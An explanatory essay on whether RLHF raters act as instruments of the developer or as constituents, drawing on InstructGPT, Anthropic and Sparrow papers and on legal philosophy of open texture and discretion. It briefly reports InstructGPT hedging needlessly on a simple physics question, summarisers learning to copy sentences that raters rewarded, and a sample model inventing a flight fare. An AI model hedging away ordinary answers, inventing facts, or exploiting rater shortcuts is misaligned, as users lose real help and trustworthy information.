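# Raters in language model training: instruments of the developer or constituents

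## How human ratings train a language model, and two views of the raters' role

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any text, including text that its developer, the organisation that trains it, would rather it did not produce. The developer then trains the model further, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, paid raters, whom many papers call annotators, labelers or crowdworkers, compare the model's outputs. They follow labeling guidelines, the developer's written instructions on how to judge an output. The developer then adjusts the model until it produces more of what the raters judged better.

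Raters' choices shape the model, and the guidelines shape the raters' choices, so it is unclear whose judgment the model reflects. On the instrument view, raters only apply the developer's judgment, and the developer remains the model's single principal. A principal is a person or body that directs someone else to act on its behalf, as a house seller does with an estate agent. On the constituent view, the guidelines leave so much open that the raters' own judgment helps decide how the model behaves. A stronger version adds that this gives raters a claim to be represented.

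### One comparison from start to finish

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its comparisons. A rater typed a message to the model, as a user would, saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In one version of the task, raters asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In another, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

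In one example from the paper, a user asks for help understanding how the US presidential election works. One response apologizes, says the model doesn't know, and suggests Google. The other confidently explains the Electoral College but makes mistakes (there are 538 electors, not 270, and a candidate needs 270 of their votes, not 250). Anthropic's researchers wrote both responses as a test item and marked the apology as better. No rater judged this pair for training, but raters can face similar choices.

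Anthropic told its raters that lying isn't helpful and that they should try to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. It did not expect them to do much fact-checking. A rater who knows the number of electors might choose the apology, and one who doesn't will probably choose the explanation. A rater might also spot the errors and choose the explanation anyway, because a mostly correct account helps more than none. It is hard to say that this rater has broken the guidelines, since a mistake is not quite a lie and the apology is not very helpful.

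The data records very little of that reasoning. Anthropic's raters could mark how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and counted all the others equally. Each remaining comparison consists of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. OpenAI collected more comparisons per prompt when it built InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how each rater ranked between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

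The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a probability. If Δ is the score of response A minus the score of response B, then

P(a rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

If the explanation scores 1.5 and the apology 0.5, then Δ is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a rater chooses the explanation is 1/1.37, or 73%. Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chose the explanation and 1.31 if the rater chose the apology. It then shifts the scores to lower the total penalty over all comparisons. The penalty depends only on the gap between the scores,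 so adding ten points to both would change nothing. When raters disagree, the size of the gap reflects how they split. If a hundred raters judged this one pair and 73 chose the explanation, the gap with the lowest penalty would be ln(73/27), which is almost exactly 1.

In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage, though its raters had earlier written example answers for the model to imitate. A rater's choice about one election question can therefore affect answers to questions that no rater saw. The reward model can also distort that choice. When Bai and colleagues ran their reward models on the election pair, the inaccurate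 explanation scored far higher than the apology. They note that the reward models had trained only on text written by models, so a passage written by researchers may have been unlike their training data.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, for instance with Direct Preference Optimization. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the question of the raters' role is nearly the same with such methods, since human choices still provide the training signal.

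### Where human ratings enter training in 2026

The InstructGPT and Anthropic papers are more than four years old, and models have since taken over part of the rating work. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, was an early example. It still used human comparisons to train the model to be helpful, but a model applying written principles judged harm.

Anthropic and Google still use human preferences in training. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It says the later training stages aim for behaviour that fits the values in Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training data for its Gemini 3 Pro models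 in a summary written for EU regulators, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has the same line. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data that the company and its vendors create, some of it with experienced professionals, but does not specifically mention preference ratings. These statements are only a sentence or two each, and none shows how much human preferences count relative to AI feedback and synthetic data.

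### The case for the instrument view

Ouyang and colleagues discuss whom InstructGPT is aligned to. One of their answers is "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by extension to OpenAI. Their reason is that the researchers write the labeling instructions and answer the raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

The chat room matters more to the argument than the instructions do. Any written rule has gaps, and if raters filled them alone, the developer's judgment would not govern the cases the rule left out. With a chat room, raters can ask about unclear cases and the developer can decide them, including cases it did not foresee.

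The developer also sets the raters' priorities and can change them. While collecting training data, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. For the final evaluations, it told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Coyne calls the raters' role here "extension": they apply the designers' judgments to cases that the designers have no time to look at. On this view, the designers have no reason to keep a label they think is wrong, and when two raters disagree, at least one of them has made an error.

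But the same section of the InstructGPT paper also says, and says first, that the model was aligned to the preferences of a set of raters. It says these preferences were influenced by the raters' instructions, by who gave those instructions, and by being paid for the work. The instrument view needs something close to "determined", which is a good deal stronger than "influenced".

### The case for the constituent view

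At Anthropic, by contrast, Bai and colleagues wanted to test training techniques rather than define "helpful" and "harmless", so for the most part, they write, "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, sort datasets by who defines such words. In a prescriptive project, the developer sets one meaning and asks raters to follow it, while in a descriptive project the raters supply the meaning. They classify Anthropic's data as descriptive.

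Bai and colleagues expect human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. Developers hire raters because they can't write down exactly what makes an answer good. If they could, a program could apply the rule and save them the wages. On this reasoning, raters contribute the judgments that the guidelines do not contain. In Anthropic's early project, roughly 20 raters produced about 80% of the data.

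Anthropic limited the raters' latitude by picking the two words, splitting them into separate tasks, and adding the gloss about lying. It also had practical reasons for allowing that latitude. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. These reasons don't imply that raters were entitled to decide anything, so Coyne reads the paper as treating their judgments as evidence. That supports the weaker form of the constituent view but does little to support the stronger one.

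### Three questions that the debate runs together

Both laboratories were describing how they meant the work to go, and that settles less than it seems to. Raters with a thick rulebook may still judge by their own lights, while raters with no rulebook may all happen to agree. To get further, it helps to ask three things separately:

- Would different raters under the same guidelines give different labels?
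- Would the difference reach the trained model?
- Would that give raters any claim on the developer?

Raters disagree about labels at least sometimes. Kirk and colleagues note that disagreement persists even with detailed guidelines and training tasks, and cite InstructGPT as one example. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, report that their raters disagreed on many items.

How much a different set of raters would have changed the model depends on whether their preferences differ in a consistent direction, and by how much. Suppose each rater in two pools has a 70% chance of choosing the explanation over the apology. Individual labels will differ, but with enough of them both pools push the score gap towards ln(70/30), about 0.85, and the two reward models will be alike. If the second pool instead splits 30 to 70, the gap becomes −0.85 and training favours the apology. If it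 splits 60 to 40, the gap is about 0.41. The explanation still scores higher, so the trained model might behave much as before.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. This small drop suggests that most of what a reward model learns is common to the raters. The experiment does not show that any group of raters would produce similar results, because all five groups came from a single team of about 40 contractors hired after a screening test. An average over all prompts can also hide a large difference on a few contested topics. Most comparisons had only one rater, so no one else could outvote an unusual choice.

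There is also evidence that a consistent bias in the labels affects the model. InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, which led raters to favour hedged answers and the reward model to score such answers highly. Bai and colleagues did measure an effect, finding that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. In both cases the bias came from the developer's instructions, not from the raters' own values. Raters' values would affect the model in the same way, but whether they bias the labels enough to matter has to be measured separately.

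Even if a model would have behaved differently with other raters, that influence doesn't give the raters a claim on the developer. OpenAI's customers also influenced InstructGPT, because their prompts made up most of the training prompts, and so did everyone whose writing was used in pretraining. If influence were enough, all of them would be constituents. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no authority over a system just by being a rater, since none of the usual grounds, such as consent, fairness or democratic representation, seems to supply it. A developer that ignores good evidence from its raters acts irrationally, which is different from wronging them.

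On Coyne's account, raters would have real authority only if they were a random or representative selection of the population and, probably, if the developer consented. Coyne argues that raters could have authority over the developer even though they answer to it and it set up the process, because organisations do create roles with power over themselves, as governments do with independent agencies. Someone would still have to grant raters that authority. The InstructGPT raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, not a representative group, and Ouyang and colleagues expressly decline to claim that researchers, raters or customers are the right source of preferences.

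People can also have a claim without having any influence over the model. Ouyang and colleagues include the wider population that a model affects among the stakeholders, and most of those people have never rated anything. Raters are owed their wages even if the developer throws away every label.

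## Working out which role a training pipeline gives its raters

A developer that asks a rater which answer is better could want any of three things, which Coyne calls extension, evidence and authority. The election question from the previous section shows how they differ.

Under extension, the rater tries to pick the answer that the developer's own researchers would pick. Under evidence, the rater gives the developer a reason to believe something. This may be a fact, such as whether the explanation of the Electoral College is correct, or other people's opinion, such as whether most users would rather have a flawed explanation than an apology. Under authority, the rater's choice works like a vote. It gives the developer a reason to train the model one way because of who the raters are, even if the developer thinks they chose badly.

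Treating raters as an extension of the developer is the instrument view, and giving them authority is the strong form of the constituent view. Treating them as a source of evidence fits neither. Raters who supply evidence do more than apply the developer's views, because they contribute judgments it did not have. But they are no more entitled to have those judgments followed than people who answer a company's survey.

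### Reading the role off four design choices

Developers rarely say which role they have in mind. To find out, Coyne looks at whom the developer selects, how it words the question, how it checks the answers and how it combines them. Each role calls for different choices:

| Role | Whom to select | How to word the question | How to check answers | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Which output best fits company policy? | Gold labels; inter-rater agreement | Majority answer |
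| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Inter-rater agreement | Majority answer |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither | Share of raters giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither | No settled rule; majority vote is a starting point |

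Gold labels are answers that the developer or its experts fix in advance. Testing raters against them makes sense if the developer wants raters to reproduce those answers. Agreement between raters is a good sign when they are all aiming at one standard, whether that is the developer's view or the truth. It is a bad target if the developer wants to know how opinion divides. If 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't, a developer that trains its raters until they agree will lose that split.

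A majority vote also hides how the raters split, but on factual questions this can be harmless or even useful. If three raters each have a 72% chance of being right and err independently, the majority will be right 81% of the time. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem.

Some design choices fit more than one role. Asking raters only whether an output is offensive, for example, fits all of them. In such cases, it helps to find out what the developer does when a rater disagrees with it. If the developer simply treats the rater as wrong, it is using the rater as an extension of itself. If it checks whether the rater knows something it doesn't, it is using the rater's answer as evidence. If it lets the answer stand despite disagreeing, it has given the rater some authority.

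### Three OpenAI projects

Coyne puts three OpenAI projects under extension. Their papers mostly bear this out, and they also show how hard extension is to achieve.

In the earliest of these papers, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to continue stories in a given style and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. They gave Scale AI, which supplied the raters, short instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. Scale did most of the checking. It taught the task to a few trusted raters, collected test items on which several of them agreed, mixed these into the freelancers' work and dropped freelancers who did badly. It only sometimes compared answers with the researchers' own labels. The freelancers were therefore matching the trusted raters, who were trying to match the OpenAI researchers.

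On two of the tasks, raters choosing the best of four texts agreed with a researcher less than half the time, while two researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. The summarizing models learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and raters still preferred their summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. The researchers suspect that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The raters' own habits shaped the model even though OpenAI had given them the extension role.

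Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tightened their control over almost every step in response. They defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments" and hired raters because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. For some comparisons in their paid training, new raters immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with its researchers often enough. It then answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements, and fired the weakest performers.

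On one set of comparisons, raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This is a success by the standard of extension, but the 73% is a problem for the instrument view. When two researchers choose different summaries, as they did in more than a quarter of cases, the developer has no single judgment for a rater to extend. Coyne lets developers treat disagreement under extension as noise, on the assumption that their own preferences are fairly uniform, but these researchers' preferences were not. Agreement between researchers reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, so part of the developer's judgment formed only through discussion.

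OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison, rather than combining several raters' answers, so that it could cover more comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common answer among three raters matched the researchers' answer 77% of the time, up from 72% for one rater. If raters made mistakes independently, the figure for three would be 81%. It is lower perhaps because raters find the same comparisons hard.

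For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs themselves, then looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on each task. They applied this cutoff loosely. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven, and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

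Coyne sees the sensitive-speech test and the self-assessment as signs of the evidence role in a pipeline otherwise built for extension. That seems right for the self-assessment, which OpenAI used to assemble a team with wide knowledge of different groups, but wrong for the sensitive-speech test, because the researchers scored it against their own labels.

The wording of the instructions is harder to classify. The published excerpt, which comes from the final evaluations, defines "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples and explains which takes priority when they conflict, as one would expect under extension. But in borderline cases, raters are supposed to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which depends on their own preference.

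### Anthropic's assistant and DeepMind's Sparrow

Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence, partly because Bai and colleagues assessed raters by reading their conversations with the model rather than filtering them by agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions with the model would also be better judges of its answers. A later check found that raters and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, but Bai and colleagues did not use this figure to remove anyone.

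Even so, Anthropic did try to steer its raters. Its researchers talked to the main group daily on Slack, where they also discussed difficult cases. Raters also had a page of detailed instructions, with sample answers and a verdict on each. In one sample, the model quotes a fare of $317 for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, though it had no way to get the real fare. The instructions call this a terrible response and tell raters never to reward such behaviour.

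Anthropic's reasons for not using gold labels were also practical. Its raters held open-ended conversations with models that kept changing, which made it hard to give everyone the same test items. The researchers tried having raters review each other's conversations, but people who raised harder topics often got lower agreement scores. They expected to find better methods later. So a missing check may mean that a developer respects its raters' judgment, or only that the developer hasn't yet found a way to test that judgment.

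Coyne's label seems least secure for Sparrow, a dialogue model from DeepMind. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice, and asked raters whether the model had broken a given rule. Coyne counts this as evidence because whether a statement breaks a rule looks like an objective matter. But someone can judge an objective matter on behalf of whoever made the rule, as a parking warden does when reporting a car on a double yellow line for the council that painted it.

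DeepMind's checks also point towards extension, because they began with practice tasks that had official answers. Raters did five to ten of these tasks, which the researchers had written, and after each one they saw the correct answer with an explanation. DeepMind then used data only from raters who passed at least 75% of a further set of checks. Those further checks covered cases that should be clear to anyone who had understood the task, so they don't show that DeepMind imposed its view on hard cases.

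The two labels can overlap. Coyne allows that a developer may simply want its raters to track the truth, in which case it will select and question them much as it would when gathering evidence. The difference in labels may also come from Coyne's method, which relies mainly on how papers describe and justify their choices. In Sparrow's case, the practices suggest a different role for the raters than the description does.

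Running the same test on a current model would be useful, but the short statements about human data that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published in 2026 give too little detail about how raters were selected, how their tasks were worded, how their work was checked and how their ratings were combined.

When a model does the rating, as in Constitutional AI, different steps have different roles. Coyne argues that the developer extends its own judgment by choosing the principles. The model that applies them draws on how people used words such as "harmful" in its pretraining text, so its ratings are closer to evidence. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant, a representative outside body chooses the principles, so the public has a say through them and the raters need no authority. Glaese and colleagues likewise hope that users and affected groups will help write future rules.

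### Why extension and authority conflict

Coyne holds that a developer cannot give the same raters both extension and authority. Representatives have authority because they speak for the public independently of the developer. The developer removes that independence if it picks them for agreeing with it, trains them on its worked examples and overrules them when they disagree. Suppose 100 representative raters split 55 to 45 against the answer the developer favours. If the developer drops 20 of the 55 for agreeing with it too rarely, its answer wins 45 to 35 in what still looks like a vote.

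A developer can decide which questions to put to the raters and how to count their answers, and then not interfere with what they answer. Coyne accepts this, and adds that the raters' answers must stay within a reasonable reading of the question. So the developer can set limits and the raters can decide within them, and the two conflict only if both control the same answer.

Authority combines more easily with evidence. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because a random draw picked the jurors. Coyne takes this comparison from the philosopher David Estlund.

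A developer that carelessly mixes its raters' roles may defeat its own purpose, which Coyne calls self-defeat. If it wants to learn community standards but removes raters who disagree with its staff, the remaining ratings will mostly reflect the staff's standards. Anthropic's Slack channel is a minor example, since advice on hard cases makes raters' judgments less independent, though the project may have needed that advice.

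Vague instructions lead to what Coyne calls fragmentation. Suppose a developer shows three raters the election pair and asks only which answer is better. One chooses the apology, thinking that Anthropic would put honesty first. Another chooses the explanation, thinking that most users would prefer it. The third chooses whichever they personally like. They may agree on every fact and still give different labels because they answered different questions, and the reward model cannot detect this from the labels.

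Coyne suggests that fragmentation partly explains why raters so often disagree, which is plausible but untested. The main example is the instruction to InstructGPT's raters to ensure that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless. This is a little unfair, because the full instructions define all three words at length.

Misattribution is a mismatch between a pipeline and the developer's public account of it. For example, a developer might remove panellists who disagree with the developer's views, then announce that a panel of ordinary people decided how its model talks about abortion. Coyne finds this failure especially troubling because responsibility for harm then seems to pass to people who had little control.

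### What authority would require

Raters may have authority even though developers nearly always ask them to judge something, such as harmfulness. A judgment gives the developer only a reason to believe something, but Coyne argues that many cases are so hard, and the questions so open, that raters are really making a decision. A rater who simply states which output they prefer needn't be reporting on anything.

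None of the pipelines above met Coyne's first condition for authority, a random or representative pool of raters. Of the nineteen InstructGPT raters who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. Sparrow's raters all lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had a degree. About 80% of Anthropic's data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, nearly all of them in the United States. When people use a model around the world, it isn't clear whom a pool should represent. Coyne speaks of "the general population", which could mean one country's population or the whole world's.

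The other condition is the developer's consent. Developers seldom give it explicitly, but Coyne thinks one can infer it from how they set up the raters' role. By that standard, OpenAI did not consent in the case of InstructGPT. It ruled on edge cases and amended its instructions as it went, and nothing in that arrangement obliged it to accept an answer it disliked.

The need for the developer's consent also weakens the strong constituent view. If raters have authority only when the developer grants it, the developer can withhold that authority however well the raters represent the public. Anyone who thinks the public is entitled to a say needs another basis for that entitlement, such as how much the model affects people.

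### Different roles for different questions

Coyne advises developers to build separate pipelines for separate qualities. For style, such as whether a model should sound excited or neutral, Coyne recommends extension, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like, because no tone is correct and the developer has a right to shape its own product. Raters would provide evidence about facts when the question is whether a medication dose is right, and evidence about community standards when the question is whether it is offensive to repeat the swear words in a popular song. They would have authority over political controversies, such as whether the model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer.

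The election example is hard to classify. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, but argues that refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Someone else could just as easily classify the question as factual, and the model might then behave differently. The developer's choice of category could therefore determine the model's behavior before any rater sees the question.

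Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness tasks showed that splitting up the work is technically feasible. Glaese and colleagues trained separate reward models for general preference and for rule-breaking, and used both to train Sparrow. But they applied the same entry requirements to all raters, so they separated the questions without separating the roles. Coyne's plan would need experts for the doses, a sample of the public for the swear words, and a panel with real power for the election. That would be expensive, and OpenAI already limited most InstructGPT comparisons to one rater because of cost.

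Judging facts would also take more than a new pool of raters. Bai and colleagues noticed that their raters often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, even though broken links are among the easiest falsehoods to catch. DeepMind showed its raters search results next to Sparrow's answers. This is cheaper than hiring experts, but Glaese and colleagues report that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement.

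The hardest part is combining the results. One answer may be accurate, offensive and politically controversial, and someone has to decide how much each score counts. Coyne points out that every pipeline already makes this decision implicitly, and proposes asking which of the three roles should govern it. Someone must still choose the people who set the weights and tell them what to weigh. Glaese and colleagues see a practical advantage in detailed rules because their relative weights can be changed after the raters have finished. If the developer makes those changes, a panel's authority over political questions depends on how much weight the developer gives its answers.

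## Why written rules leave decisions to the people who apply them

A developer that wants raters to judge as it would can respond to bad labels by writing more detailed guidance. DeepMind divided good conduct into 23 rules, and OpenAI showed the raters of its summaries which answers its researchers had chosen and why. Philosophers of language and law have argued that such guidance can reduce the number of cases people must decide for themselves but can't eliminate them. If they are right, that is a problem for the instrument view, which requires every label to reflect the developer's judgment.

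### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. As Shapiro and Roberts explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the word's past use nor any other fact settles whether the word applies. Waismann's example is a cat. Suppose the animal next door, which you have seen, stroked and heard purr, later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. You could call it an extraordinary cat or a new species, but people who learned the word "cat" never learned which to call it, because nobody had needed to know.

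Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but anyone who needs a sharper word can stipulate that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. With open texture, the writer of a definition doesn't know where the next doubt will come from, so can't settle it in advance. Waismann thought that even a chemist's definition of gold would leave us unsure about a substance that passed every test for gold but also gave off a new kind of radiation.

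Many philosophers reject the gold example because they think "gold" refers to whatever shares gold's underlying nature, so science can discover where the boundary lies. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this. The objection hardly applies to labeling guidelines, because science will not discover the boundary of "harmful" or "respectful".

Doubtful cases can also be realistic. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's dictionary entry on open texture, which uses the word "mother" as its example. The word is clear enough until medicine makes it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. People can then extend the word, restrict it or coin new terms, such as "gestational mother". Someone has to choose among these options, and the new terms may have open texture too.

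### Vehicles in the park

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, so it falls within what Hart calls the word's core of settled meaning. Bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes fall in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether the word applies. Hart writes that whoever classifies these objects "must make a decision which is not dictated". A judge can use logic to work out what follows from classifying a toy car as a vehicle, but not to decide whether it is one. The decision can still be reasonable if the judge considers what the rule is meant to achieve.

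*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's later book *The Concept of Law*, gives two reasons why better drafting would not remove the penumbra: lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are partly unsettled. Whoever banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars, but may never have weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Until that case arises, the lawmaker has no view on it for anyone to discover. Rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but not end it, because they also use general words.

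Hart was equally firm that rules have a core of clear cases. Judges who treated every case as open would not be following rules at all, he argued, and "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines". Some subjects have much wider penumbras than others. A rule against killing works well because few circumstances outweigh a death, and lawmakers can list most of them, such as self-defence. A duty to take "reasonable care" covers such varied situations that people have to judge nearly every one afresh.

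Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, thought that Hart had misunderstood even the easy cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asks what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car, yet it is far from clear that the rule against vehicles in the park forbids the memorial. Fuller argues that we exclude a noisy car without hesitation because it would defeat any purpose the rule is likely to have, such as quiet or the safety of walkers.

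Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger slept, but a judge who fined the other man instead would arguably be more faithful to the law.

According to Dajović's *Hart's judicial discretion revisited*, Hart later conceded that the "obvious or agreed" purpose of a rule can settle a case that its words leave open. A developer can explain why it wrote a rule, and raters who know the reason will have fewer cases to decide for themselves. But Hart's concession covers only purposes that are obvious or agreed, and developers often have several purposes.

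The case for raters' discretion requires only that competent people sometimes read the same guideline, understand it and still reach different answers. It doesn't depend on the more radical conclusion that Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule seem to support, or on later arguments like them. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a pupil who has learned to add two continues correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, convinced that he is still doing the same thing. In 1982 Saul Kripke developed the puzzle with "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. He asked what fact about someone who has never added larger numbers shows that they meant plus and not quus. Wright (1975), in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates*, makes the related point that one can state the rule for using the word "red", but stating it won't give anyone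 the ability to recognize red things. If Kripke's sceptic is right, nothing determines what the developer meant either, or that a car is a vehicle, so the sceptic's argument can't be used to separate the labels that guidelines settle from the ones they leave open.

### Weak and strong discretion

*The Model of Rules*, by the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967), distinguishes several senses of "discretion". A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in a weak sense, because the order takes judgment to carry out. In a second weak sense, a person has discretion when nobody can overturn their decision, as with some umpires' calls in baseball. If the lieutenant had told the sergeant to pick any five men, the sergeant would have had strong discretion, because no standard from the lieutenant would have governed the choice. Others could still criticize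 him for choosing carelessly, but not for disobeying.

Dworkin argued that judges have only weak discretion even when no rule settles a case, because legal principles still bind them. He held that a rule decides any case it applies to, whereas a principle has weight, and another principle can outweigh it without making it invalid. In 1889 a New York court considered whether a young man who had poisoned his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The statutes on wills seemed to allow it. The court refused on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, although the law lets people do so in some other situations.

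Hart had already considered the idea that the right answer lies hidden in the law for judges to draw out. He thought it clearer to admit that the law is incomplete and judges have to complete it. In a 1956 lecture, he placed discretion between following a clear rule and pleasing oneself. In Hart's examples, as Dajović reports them, someone who stands for the national anthem is following a rule, and someone who takes a martini instead of a sherry because they like martinis is pleasing themselves. Discretion requires a choice that one could defend as wise or sound.

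Hart also distinguished express discretion, which lawmakers deliberately grant, from tacit discretion, which arises because a rule doesn't yield a single answer. Anthropic gave its early raters express discretion when it let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless". Raters with a detailed rulebook still have tacit discretion, even if the developer never meant to give them any.

A defender of the instrument view could follow Dworkin and argue that labeling guidelines contain principles as well as rules, and that a good rater looks for the answer that best fits all of them together. Raters would then be interpreting the developer's standards without adding to them. How well this argument works depends on whether the standards together favour one answer.

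### An invented guideline

Suppose a developer gives its raters the instructions "Do not give medical advice" and "Be helpful". A user asks about her blood pressure tablets. One response tells her to double the dose, and the other tells her to ask the doctor who prescribed them. Raters will choose the second, and they needn't think about what "medical advice" means because, as with Fuller's noisy car, every likely purpose of the guideline supports that choice. If a novelist had asked for a scene in which an incompetent doctor tells a patient to double her dose, the response would contain the same words without giving anyone medical advice.

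Suppose the developer wrote the guideline for a chatbot that has since gained the ability to set reminders on a user's phone. A user uploads a photograph of a pill bottle marked "one tablet twice daily" and asks for reminders. One response sets them for 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., while the other asks the user to check the times with a pharmacist first. Choosing the times could count as medical advice because it affects how someone takes a drug, but it is also roughly what a secretary would do. The developer hadn't thought about reminders, so the guideline has a gap of the kind Waismann and Hart describe.

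Two instructions can conflict even when the wording of each is clear. Suppose raters are told to prefer the more helpful response and to avoid rewarding medical advice. A father writes at 2 a.m. that his two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks whether it can wait until morning. One response tells him that a fever at this age needs a doctor tonight. The other apologizes and says it can't give medical advice. The first is clearly both medical advice and more helpful. Even with sharper definitions of "medical advice" and "helpful", a rater would still have to decide which instruction has more weight.

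A rule's purpose may not help either. A developer might ban medical advice to protect users from mistakes, which favours telling the father to find a doctor. It might also want to protect itself from lawsuits, which could favour the refusal. If it has both purposes and has never ranked them, Dworkin's ideal interpreter has little basis for choosing between the two responses.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. The raters have three principles: be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce patients' anxiety. One response warns of depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour, another promises that the user is healthy, and a third sends them straight to a doctor. All three principles are sensible, but the response a rater prefers depends on how that rater ranks them. Buyl and colleagues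 use the term "alignment discretion" for the room raters have to decide which output is better.

### What a longer rule would settle

The developer could replace its ban with something more precise:

*Do not diagnose a user's condition or recommend a drug, a dose or a change of treatment. You may repeat information from a drug's label or from official health guidance. If the symptoms suggest an emergency, tell the user to get medical help at once.*

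This is a real improvement, but it also brings new words for raters to interpret.

| Case | What the longer rule settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling a dose | It forbids this explicitly | Very little |
| Pill reminders | The model may repeat "twice daily" | Whether choosing 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. goes beyond the label |
| The feverish baby | The model may send the father to a doctor in an emergency | Whether a rater with no medical training will see a fever alone as an emergency |
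| A user who can't sleep asks about melatonin | The model may not recommend a drug | Whether melatonin, a supplement in American shops and a prescription medicine in Britain, is a "drug" |
| A user asks how much alcohol is safe | The model may repeat official guidance | Which country's guidance to use when they differ |

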